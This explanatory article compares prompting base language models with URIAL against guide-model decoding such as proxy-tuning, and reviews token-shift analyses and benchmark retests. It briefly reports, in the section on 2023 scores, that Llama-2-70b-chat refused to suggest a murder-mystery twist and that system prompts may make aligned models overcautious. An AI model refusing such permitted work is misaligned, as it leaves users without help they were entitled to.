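# Prompted base models compared with guide-model decoding

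## Base models and two ways to steer them without training

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text. It learns facts, grammar and a good deal of reasoning from its training data, but it makes a poor assistant because nothing in that training taught it that a question calls for an answer. Developers normally fix this with further training on example conversations and human preferences, which produces an aligned model, the kind used in chatbots. Since 2023, researchers have also looked for ways to make a base model behave like an assistant without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets).

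A research group that has a base model with 70 billion weights, but no aligned version of it, could steer the model in two ways without training. It could write a prompt with instructions and a few sample answers, and place it before every question. Or it could download a small aligned model, perhaps a tenth of the size, and run it beside the large one to influence its choice of words. The prompt takes an afternoon to write and gives the model extra text to read. The small model needs its own memory, as well as software to connect it to the large one. The question is whether the prompt works as well as the small model.

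Groups with new base models face some version of this choice. The team behind Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, chose training and also released two instruction-following versions. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains that the team did this because people find it hard to judge a model by talking to it when it has not learned to answer questions.

### What a base model does with a question

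In a typical example from *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) asked Llama-2-70b, the largest base model in Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family, whether making people change their passwords every few months helps security. The model replied that the practice doesn't help and wastes time and money. It then wrote a new instruction asking for the best way to protect a password, and answered that too.

The opening reply is blunt but usable. The problem is the text that follows. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four such problems: base models repeat the question, add further questions, give background instead of an answer, or give answers that people do not much like because they are incoherent or lack useful detail.

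Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's output is a statistically likely continuation of the text so far, and that readers should not take it for an attempt at a correct answer. They point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, each followed by an explanation of the mistake. A base model that completes a multiple-choice question with the wrong letter, and then explains why that letter is wrong, is therefore matching its training data, not malfunctioning.

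### How the next word comes out

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model reads all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "The", "What" and "Sure", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits count, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Adding 2 to "Sure" alone brings it level with "The", at 42% each, and anything more would make it the favourite. Anyone who can adjust the logits can therefore steer the text without touching the model that produced them.

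The software then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which several settings adjust. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the leading token in the toy example rises from 67% to 87%, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, which helps prevent loops.

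Decoding settings matter more for base models than one might guess. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) varied them for Mistral-7B-v0.2, a small open model, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* With temperature 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, the unprompted base model scored 6.61 out of 10 on the opening questions of MT-Bench, a test of instruction following. With URIAL, a fixed prompt of instructions and three example answers, it scored 7.00. Temperature affected the unprompted base model most and the aligned version very little. Part of a steering method's apparent effect can therefore come from the decoding settings used with it, so a fair comparison has to hold them fixed.

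### The training that both methods avoid

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, insert special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and train the model to predict the response token by token. The objective is the same as in the original training, but only the response counts towards it. The model also learns to produce an end marker when the answer is complete, so it stops instead of running on. Meta collected 27,540 such examples for the chat versions of its model, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

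Preference training works on whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons for RLHF. Later techniques such as direct preference optimization do not use a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format and that preference training largely changes style.

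RLHF can require a lot of compute. Fei and colleagues cite 11,776 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors for the RLHF stage of a single model, Tulu 3 405B, and a developer with several sizes of model has to repeat the training for each one.

Two later changes limit how well the older experiments apply to current models. Lambert describes a newer training stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which raises performance in fields such as mathematics. The Llama 2 chat models and most of the other aligned models in this literature were built before this stage became standard. *OctoThinker* (2025) and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) also report that developers increasingly mix instruction data into the late stages of pre-training, so a base model from 2025 or 2026 may well answer a bare question far better than the Llama 2 base models did.

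"Alignment" has a narrow meaning in this research. Fei and colleagues define it in a footnote as enabling a model to follow instructions, and distinguish this from the broader sense of conforming to human values. Lin and colleagues use it slightly more broadly, to mean answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, separate functional alignment, which is doing tasks accurately and reliably, from normative alignment, which covers safety, ethics and personal preferences. Most experiments on prompts and guide models test functional alignment and the refusal of harmful requests, and give no evidence about whether an AI system has good goals.

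### A prompt or a second model

In-context alignment uses the base model's tendency to continue text in the same pattern. If the prompt contains three questions, each with a polite and well-organised answer, then a fourth question will most likely be followed by a similar answer. A prompt with such examples is called a few-shot prompt, and one without any is a zero-shot prompt. A system prompt can come before the examples and give general rules, such as to be helpful, be honest and decline dangerous requests. All of the steering happens before the model writes its first word. The method needs no access to logits and no second model, but the prompt takes up part of the limited amount of text the model can read at once.

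A guide model steers the base model while it generates an answer. Researchers hope the large base model will supply the knowledge and the small aligned model the manner of answering. Proxy-tuning adds to the large model's logits the difference between a small aligned model's logits and those of its own base version, while Nudging inserts the guide's words only where the large model is uncertain. The small model can come from a different family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) steered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of one-billion-weight models from OLMo 2, an open family from another developer. Unlike a fixed prompt, a guide can respond to what the base model has just written, but it needs the base model's probabilities at each step, which many commercial services do not provide in full.

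### Why the prompt is the right baseline

Papers on guide models tend to report gains over a base model that received only the question. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, found that Llama-2-70B solved 9.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Proxy-tuning with small 7B models raised this to 32.0%, and Meta's chat version reached 51.8%. But the *Llama 2* report gives a higher score than either, 56.8%, for the same base model when the prompt contained eight worked problems.

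Those figures show that 9.6% is a bad estimate of how much arithmetic the base model can do, but not that prompting beats proxy-tuning. The test set-ups differed, and eight solved mathematics problems give the model much more specific guidance than a general assistant prompt. The same pattern appears on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Fei and colleagues measured 26.6% for Llama-2-70b with a bare instruction, while Meta obtained 68.9% with five examples in the prompt. Google's Gemma-2-27b scored only 17.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Ignorance alone would not put a model below chance, so much of its output presumably contained no usable answer.

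Scoring rules can further lower a base model's unaided score. On mathematics tasks, Fei and colleagues take the last number in the response as the answer, so a base model that solves the problem and then starts another can be marked wrong unless the experimenters cut off the extra text.

An unprompted base model is therefore a weak baseline. Almost any method that gets it to answer and then stop will produce a large gain, even if a paragraph of instructions would do as much. The group with the 70-billion-weight model can use the prompt with almost no extra work, so it needs to know how much a guide model adds on top of the prompt. Lin and colleagues offered their prompt to other researchers as a "strong baseline" for this kind of comparison.

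Liu and colleagues gave each model only the question, without examples, because the Llama 2 chat models had trouble following the format of examples in a prompt and they wanted to treat every model alike. This is a sensible way to find out how close proxy-tuning comes to real fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether a fuller prompt would have come as close.

### The tests and who marks them

Five tests recur in the experiments.

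- just-eval-instruct: 1,000 instructions that Lin and colleagues drew from existing collections. GPT-4 grades answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT grades the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones.
- MT-Bench: 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so that it covers two turns of a conversation. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.
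- AlpacaEval: 805 instructions. A language model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of wins.
- GSM8K: word problems in grade-school mathematics, each with a single number as its answer.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Frontier models now routinely exceed 90% on it, as *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) notes, so it no longer separates the best systems, but it still separates the older models in these experiments.

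GSM8K and MMLU have answer keys. Fei and colleagues used GPT-4o to match MMLU answers against the key, but that is a much narrower job than grading quality. The scores on just-eval-instruct, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval come from a language model grading quality, and such judges have known biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier work showing that they can favour answers because of their position, longer answers, and their own output. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of judge models in several languages, found that they favoured the first answer on every criterion tested. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases. The preference for longer answers varied by model, and two small judges showed it slightly less than people did.

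The order of answers cannot affect scores on just-eval-instruct or in MT-Bench's single-answer grading, because the judge sees one answer at a time, but length and polish still can. Both the prompt and the guide model work largely by changing an answer's style, so a judge that favors long, courteous, neatly numbered answers may overestimate how much either improves the content. Lin and colleagues checked their judge against people and found 87.8% agreement on which of two answers was better. That is good enough to trust a wide gap between two methods, but gaps of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, which are common in this literature, deserve more suspicion.

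## Which tokens alignment changes

Prompting a base model and decoding with a guide model are both substitutes for alignment training, so comparing them requires knowing how that training changes a model's choice of tokens. In December 2023, Lin and colleagues published a way to measure this. They took answers written by an aligned model and checked how highly the base version of the same model ranked each token. The base model usually ranked the same token first. People who think a prompt can replace alignment training often base their argument on this result, but how much it supports them depends on how the measurement works.

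### Ranking each token

The procedure needs an aligned model and the base model from which its developers trained it. It has four steps:

1. Give the aligned model a question and let it write a complete answer by greedy decoding.
2. Give the base model the same question, followed by the first part of that answer, up to but not including token $t$.
3. Sort the base model's candidates for the next token by probability.
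4. Find the token that the aligned model actually wrote at position $t$, and record its place in the sorted list.

The researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 for every token in the answer. They call the recorded place the base rank, $\eta$. If $q$ is the question and $o_t$ is the aligned model's token at position $t$, then

$$\eta_t = 1 + \text{the number of tokens } v \text{ with } P_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > P_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

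where $o_{<t}$ stands for the answer so far. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3. At an unshifted position, both models would write the same token under greedy decoding. At a marginal position the base model would write something else, but might well produce the aligned token if the software sampled. At a shifted position it probably would not.

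In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the user asks who created Superman. The aligned model's response includes a thank-you, names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and describes them as two American comic book "artists and writers". After "comic book", the base model gives "writers" a probability of 58%, the fragment "cre" 16% and "artists" 13%. "Artists" has a base rank of 3, so the position is marginal. The aligned model gives "artists" and "writers" nearly equal probabilities, 48% and 45%. Either word would have been true, so a position can leave the unshifted class without any change in the substance of the answer.

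The two models receive slightly different text. The aligned model receives its official chat format, including a system prompt requesting helpful and safe answers. The base model receives a short template that labels the question as a query and the text after it as an answer. Because this template indicates that an answer should follow, the experiment tests a lightly prompted base model.

### Mostly the same words

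For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of tokens over 1,000 examples were unshifted, and that 92.2% were among the base model's top three. They also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and Mistral-7B with its fine-tuned version. Across the three pairs, only 5% to 7% of positions were shifted. This range is slightly inconsistent with the first result, which leaves 7.8% of tokens outside the top three, but the difference matters little.

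The measured rate of disagreement depends strongly on the cut-off. The 5% to 7% figure counts only positions where the aligned model's token is outside the base model's top three, but greedy decoding uses only the top token. When agreement requires the same top token, Llama-2-7b and its chat version disagree at 22.3% of positions. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token at about 45 positions.

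The tokens that shift most often are stylistic. Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), and others start a list ("Here", "including", "1"). "However", "Instead", "cannot" and "sorry" introduce a warning or a refusal. "Rem", the first part of "Remember", usually leads to a closing reminder. Facts mostly appear at unshifted positions. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have written the word "Chihuahua" and most of the details of the animal's weight and length.

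This is good evidence that alignment training changes style a great deal, but weaker evidence that it leaves content unchanged, because a list of the most frequently shifted tokens is biased towards common words. "However" can shift in hundreds of answers, while a corrected date or surname may shift only once and would then be missing from the list.

Shifts also become rarer as the answer goes on. Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the base and aligned models' predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, fell on average along the answer, while the base model's probability for the aligned token rose. After about the first five tokens, the aligned token's average base rank was already below 5. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with Llama 2, with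 the largest differences in roughly the first ten tokens. This makes sense because once an answer has greeted the user and begun a numbered list, there is little doubt about what sort of text it is. Fei and colleagues found that a base model's uncertainty also predicts where the aligned model will disagree with it.

### Steps in a calculation

Liu and colleagues looked at the question from another direction. They compared Llama-2-13B with its proxy-tuned version. At each step they took the proxy-tuned model's most likely token, $x_t$, and calculated how much the steering had raised its probability:

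$$\Delta_t = p_{\text{proxy-tuned}}(x_t) - p_{\text{base}}(x_t)$$

Unlike the base rank, this measure picks up a change in probability even when the order of the tokens stays the same.

In the GSM8K mathematics problems, the average rise in probability was 0.131 for tokens to the left of an equals sign and 0.056 for tokens to the right (p < 0.0001). For example, if a farmer has 13 eggs left and bakes four of them into muffins, the model must choose to subtract 4 from 13 to write the left side of "13 − 4 = 9". After that, only one answer is correct.

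Liu and colleagues conclude that proxy-tuning helps more with formulating the reasoning than with stating facts. The tokens on the left side of an equation are reasoning steps rather than style, since subtracting the wrong number gives the wrong answer. However, part of the gap between the two sides may come from how they are compared. After "13 − 4 =", a base model probably already gives "9" a high probability, which leaves little room for a rise. The left side often allows several correct routes, and proxy-tuning may sometimes just favour one over another.

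They also listed the words whose probability rose most in answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Among words that appeared at least 100 times, the top ten were "Here", "Additionally", "There", "While", "several", "It", "provide", "respect", "common" and "personal". At least two of these words can change what an answer claims, though all ten look purely stylistic out of context. "There" typically began the phrase "There is no scientific", and "common" typically appeared in "is a common myth". Such phrases determine whether the answer endorses or rejects the misconception.

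Chen and colleagues give an example in which the shifted token clearly affects content. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. Llama 2's base model added the three prices and answered $203. The chat version worked through the items and reached the correct total, $694. At 15 tokens in the chat version's answer, the base model's first choice was different. Most of these differences affected only wording or layout, such as "To" in place of a heading mark. But at the first digit of the total, the base model's first choice was 8 instead of 6.

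To estimate how much of alignment is this shallow, Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the base model, which produces the logits, to imitate the chat version. They reasoned that this layer can change how the model words its output, but not how the earlier layers relate the tokens to one another. Retraining it eliminated unsafe answers on a set of harmful requests. On GSM8K, it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0% (the chat version scored 23.0%) and the 13B model's from 6.6% to 22.6% (the chat version scored 32.4%). The shallow part therefore accounts for a little over half of the chat versions' gain in arithmetic. But even this part is hard to call mere style, because it includes setting out a solution in steps, which helps the model reach the right number.

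### The base model reads the aligned model's text

A more basic limit of the token-shift measurement is that the base model never has to continue from its own errors. At the fiftieth token, it is given the 49 tokens that the aligned model wrote, and if its prediction is wrong, the experiment replaces it with the aligned token before moving on. The 77.7% is therefore the rate at which the base model predicts the aligned model's next token when all the earlier tokens are also the aligned model's. It doesn't measure how much of an assistant's answer the base model would write on its own.

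A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the two models agreed at each token with probability 0.777, independently of all the other tokens, the chance that the base model alone would reproduce the first ten tokens would be

$$0.777^{10} \approx 0.08$$

or about one in twelve. On average it would match about three and a half tokens before its first departure. Independence is a simplification. Disagreements bunch at the beginning of an answer, so the true chance of getting through the first ten tokens is probably lower still, while long runs of agreement are more likely further on.

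A base model can depart from the aligned model's text without harm. If it opens with "Siegel and Shuster created Superman", it has answered the question even though it left out the aligned model's thanks. Lin and colleagues point out that a few tokens of the right kind can be enough, since a base model given "Thank you for asking! The" will often go on to answer fluently. But the first departure can also lead to a repeated question or a string of invented ones. Base ranks cannot distinguish the two outcomes, so checking requires generating text from the base model.

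### Newer models and other kinds of training

All of Lin and colleagues' model pairs date from 2023. Researchers have since applied the same idea to newer models, including models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with checkable answers. The results depend heavily on the type of training.

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with the same three classes. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning problems derived from computer programs, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own attempts at each problem. Fine-tuning shifted 5.5% of positions, about the same as in 2023, while reinforcement learning shifted only 0.2%. The starting models had apparently already been through assistant or reasoning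 training, so these figures measure the effect of an extra round of training rather than the full difference between a raw base model and an assistant.

*ADEPT* (2025) applies the same classes to continued pre-training, in which developers train an existing model further on text from a specialised field. In two comparisons on MMLU questions, ordinary continued pre-training shifted 5.6% and 4.4% of positions. Continued pre-training is meant to add knowledge, yet it leaves about as many tokens unchanged as alignment does, so a low shift rate is weak evidence that training taught only style.

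| Source | Training between the two models | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Fine-tuning and RLHF (Llama-2-7b) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| *ADEPT* | Continued pre-training, first comparison | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
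| *ADEPT* | Continued pre-training, second comparison | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics questions by different methods. The average token moved 0.98 places in the base model's ranking after reinforcement learning and 10.6 places after supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions. In the answer to one short puzzle, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after fine-tuning, though these counts, unlike the averages, partly reflect the length of the answers. When the fine-tuned model was asked for a resignation email, its shifted tokens included "Wait" and "Alternatively", habits from its mathematics training that the task did not call for.

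The likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own text, which makes some of what it already does more common, while fine-tuning trains it to copy sentences it might never have written. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide direct support for this in *Sparse but Critical*, which compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, called DAPO and SimpleRL after their training recipes. The probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Where they clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was still in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. These figures imply that fewer than about 4% of positions for DAPO, and about 0.2% or fewer for SimpleRL, would count as shifted on Lin and colleagues'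 scale.

The words that shift are different too. In Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run, they included "count", "sum" and "determined", which are used in working through a problem. Meng and colleagues warn against reading much into such lists, because models can disagree on a word in one position and agree on it in another. "The" was among the most frequent words at positions where their models disagreed, but the models agreed at most of its occurrences.

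Disagreement also doesn't always decline as the answer goes on. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-weight reasoning model write solutions and checked whether much smaller models would have chosen the same tokens. With an ordinary base model of 1.5 billion weights, disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens early in the response, then climbed back to around 30% and stayed there. It was concentrated at the start of sentences, in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The difference in size could explain some of this, but probably not most of it, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights agreed with the large one throughout. A reasoning model seems to renew its manner with every sentence, whereas an assistant's manner is mostly set in its first few words.

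### How much a few tokens can matter

Two of the 2026 studies partly address the prefix problem. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) took solutions to mathematics problems that Qwen3-0.6B-Base had generated itself and measured, at each token, how far an 8-billion-weight reasoning model disagreed with it. Disagreement was still concentrated in about 8% of tokens, and it peaked around a twentieth of the way through the solution. Words that plan the next step made up 1.9% of all tokens, but 14.1% of the 1% with the strongest disagreement. Feeding the base model good text therefore does not fully explain the sparsity. However, the reasoning model was more than ten times larger, so the disagreements reflect size as well as training.

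Meng and colleagues tested the effect of the differing tokens by having Qwen2.5-32B solve problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and inserting a token from the SimpleRL version wherever the two models' probabilities diverged strongly. The base model alone solved about 8% of the problems. Changing an average of 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, raised this to more than 25%, matching the SimpleRL version. The DAPO version was much stronger, and matching it required about 280 changed tokens, or 7.8% of the text, which raised the score above 44%.

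In the reverse experiment, the SimpleRL model wrote the solutions and the researchers replaced about 29 of its tokens with the base model's choices. Its score fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%, which erased the whole benefit of the training. Competition problems are probably an extreme case, since one bad step can ruin a long solution, whereas a chatty answer about Superman can survive much more rewording. Still, two models can agree on 95% of tokens and differ greatly in accuracy. Most of the base model's replacements were plausible in context, and the solutions went wrong later.

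## Aligning a base model with a prompt

Lin and colleagues also used a prompt to have base models write their own answers. Their method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), puts about 670 words in front of every question. In December 2023 they reported that two base models with this prompt scored higher than the aligned versions their developers had released. In most retests on stronger models, the aligned versions have scored higher. The retests also show fairly well which parts of the prompt matter.

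### What the prompt contains

Lin and colleagues begin with a system prompt they adapted from the one for Meta's Llama 2 chat models. It introduces the text that follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, then sets rules for the assistant's answers. They should be helpful, honest, well structured, detailed and engaging, and must contain nothing harmful or illegal. The assistant may decline controversial topics.

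The label "Query" precedes each question and "Answer" precedes each reply, with three backticks before and after the text of each. When the prompt ends with a new question and an empty "Answer" heading, the most likely continuation is an answer. The model can mark the end of its answer with closing backticks, and software can discard anything after them.

Base models depend heavily on such cues. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested 14 versions of a prompt after which the model's next token should express a decision. Replacing a rigid JSON ending with a looser one reduced the probability on the decision tokens from about 90% to below 10%. The cues also have to be ordinary text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from 2025, produced gibberish when the prompt used the chat format's special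 tokens, which it could not parse.

The three examples make up most of the prompt. In one, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer expresses sympathy, declines to help, and suggests talking to a trusted person or reporting the crime. In another, the model plays a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the answer lists six lawful techniques. In the last, the user asks for common types of renewable energy, and the answer describes five, from solar to biomass, in a few sentences each.

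The two longer answers both greet the user, restate the question as a statement, give a numbered list in which each item has a topic, a colon and some details, and finish with a short summary and an offer of more help. Lin and colleagues took this pattern from ChatGPT and GPT-4 because people often disliked a base model's plainer answers even when the facts were right. They also included words that their token analysis had found to shift. The short refusal, for example, contains "sorry", "However", "cannot" and "Remember".

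### Plain, retrieved and restyled examples

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three simpler or more elaborate prompts on Llama-2-7b. The bare template has only the labels and the question. The plain-example prompt adds a few questions with plain answers. For example, the answer to the question about renewable energy is little more than "Solar energy, wind energy".

Retrieved-example prompting chooses new examples for every question. Lin and colleagues collected 800,000 instructions with answers and used a small model to turn each instruction into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new question, the software finds the instructions whose vectors are nearest to the question's and puts them in the prompt with their answers. Because the prompt changes each time, the system cannot reuse stored computation, as it can with URIAL's fixed text.

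| Method on Llama-2-7b | Average of six scores | Average without safety | Safety | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare template | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Plain examples | 3.18 | 3.42 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.72 | 4.03 | 2.17 | 157 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.33 | 4.34 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Meta's chat version | 4.47 | 4.36 | 5.00 | 247 |

URIAL beats retrieved examples by 0.61 points, but more than half of that lead comes from safety, and without it the lead shrinks to about 0.3. URIAL always includes a refusal, while the retrieved examples presumably seldom did. Even so, three fixed examples about thieves, detectives and wind turbines work better than examples chosen to resemble the question, which is surprising and suggests that the style of the examples matters more than their topic. However, the Allen Institute for AI, where most of the team worked, describes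 URIAL as adding both styled answers and a system prompt to plain-example prompting, and these scores do not separate the effects of the two.

Llama-2-7b with URIAL matched Meta's chat version on the five qualities other than safety. A longer prompt with eight examples raised the safety score to 4.97, nearly closing that gap, but the other five scores dropped. The exact choice of examples seemed to matter little. Mistral-7B averaged 4.64 with a different set of three examples in the same style, compared with 4.63 with the original set.

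### The 2023 scores against aligned models

In the best-known result, the two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their instruct or chat versions did. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama-2-70b with URIAL averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for the chat version, and it reached 4.62 even with a single example in the prompt. On the same test, the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT scored 4.75 and GPT-4 scored about 4.80.

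GPT-4 graded all of the qualities except safety, and was told to judge clarity by good structure, depth by thoroughness and engagement by a human-like tone. URIAL's system prompt instructs the model to write well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone, so it describes almost word for word three of the five qualities that GPT-4 graded. Users may well want those qualities too, but the aligned models ran with their developers' recommended system prompts, which didn't match the grading criteria as closely.

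Length probably explains little of the result. Mistral-7B wrote longer answers with URIAL than its aligned version did, 186 words against 155, which may have helped it. But Llama-2-70b with URIAL beat its aligned version with much shorter answers, 171 words against 258.

Human annotators saw less of a difference. Lin and colleagues showed them pairs of answers to 100 of the questions. For Mistral-7B, the annotators called 71.1% of the pairs a tie, preferred URIAL in 20.0% and preferred the aligned model in 8.9%. For Llama-2-70b, they called 75.1% a tie, preferred URIAL in 16.5% and preferred the aligned model in 8.4%. These results are stronger evidence of parity on ordinary requests than of an advantage for URIAL.

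The aligned models used for comparison were also fairly weak. Mistral-7B-Instruct had been fine-tuned but had no preference training. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, it answered no, while the base model with URIAL correctly named Meta. Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, citing the need to avoid harmful content. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the recommended system prompts may make some aligned models overcautious. They also do not suggest dropping alignment training altogether, since coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still require it.

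### The retest on MT-Bench

In May 2024 Zhao and colleagues compared URIAL with aligned models on MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of the questions in the 2023 test. They included several newer base models, among them the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use. Most of the URIAL scores come from the method's own code repository, so a set-up unfavourable to URIAL is unlikely to explain the poor ones.

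| Base model | First turn: URIAL / aligned | Second turn: URIAL / aligned | Average: URIAL / aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
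| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

In the retest, URIAL still beat the aligned versions of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 on the opening questions, which is consistent with the 2023 result for the models that Lin and colleagues used. It lost to the aligned version of every other model, by a large margin for the newer ones.

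The gap opened between the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, when the first-turn score with URIAL rose by only 0.10 and the aligned version's rose by 1.59. Either Meta's alignment training had improved a great deal, or URIAL was bringing out less of what the newer base model could do. Zhao and colleagues raise the second possibility. They found that the best examples varied from one base model to another, and nobody had chosen URIAL's examples with Llama 3 or GPT-4 in mind.

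GPT-4's score of 8.99 may be inflated, because GPT-4 was also the judge and language models can favour their own output. That bias cannot explain the Llama 3 results, because GPT-4 wrote neither of the answers being compared.

The results by type of question only partly support the idea that a prompt supplies style and training adds skill. With Llama-3-70B, URIAL fell behind by about 3.5 points in coding, mathematics and extracting facts from a text, but by only one to two points elsewhere, which fits the idea. With GPT-4-Base, it fell behind by less than a point in mathematics but by about four points in the humanities, where a well-organised essay should have been enough. Each category has only ten questions, so neither pattern is very reliable.

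### Why the second turn is weaker

URIAL did much worse on MT-Bench's follow-up questions. These second-turn questions account for nearly three quarters of the overall gap for Llama-3-70B and about four fifths for GPT-4-Base.

During a conversation, URIAL's software adds the earlier question and answer to the prompt as another example. The three original examples are single exchanges on unrelated subjects, so none of them shows an answer that builds on a previous one. Lin and colleagues presented a four-turn conversation about Bloody Mary cocktails as a success, but Llama-2-7b opened three of its four replies with "Hello!", as though each were the first. When the user asked for a name for a customised version of the drink, seven of the ten suggestions were "The Bloody Mary" or that name with a word such as "Deluxe" added.

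Zhao and colleagues found that adding more single-exchange examples made the second turn worse, which supports this explanation. They then turned some of the examples into two-turn conversations by having GPT-4o write follow-up questions and answers. Adding three of these conversations to URIAL, separated by a line of text from the single exchanges, raised the second-turn score of Mistral-7B-v0.2 from 5.55 to 6.31 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.71. This closed roughly half of the gap with the aligned versions. First-turn scores also rose slightly. Six two-turn conversations worked no better than three.

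The published second-turn scores are therefore low partly because that particular prompt lacks two-turn examples. A fair baseline for conversations should include them, although about half of the loss remains even then.

### Which parts do the work

With URIAL's decoding settings rather than MT-Bench's defaults, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the opening questions without the prompt and 7.00 with it. The aligned version scored 8.06, so the prompt closed only about a quarter of the gap between the unprompted and aligned models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it closed about a third.

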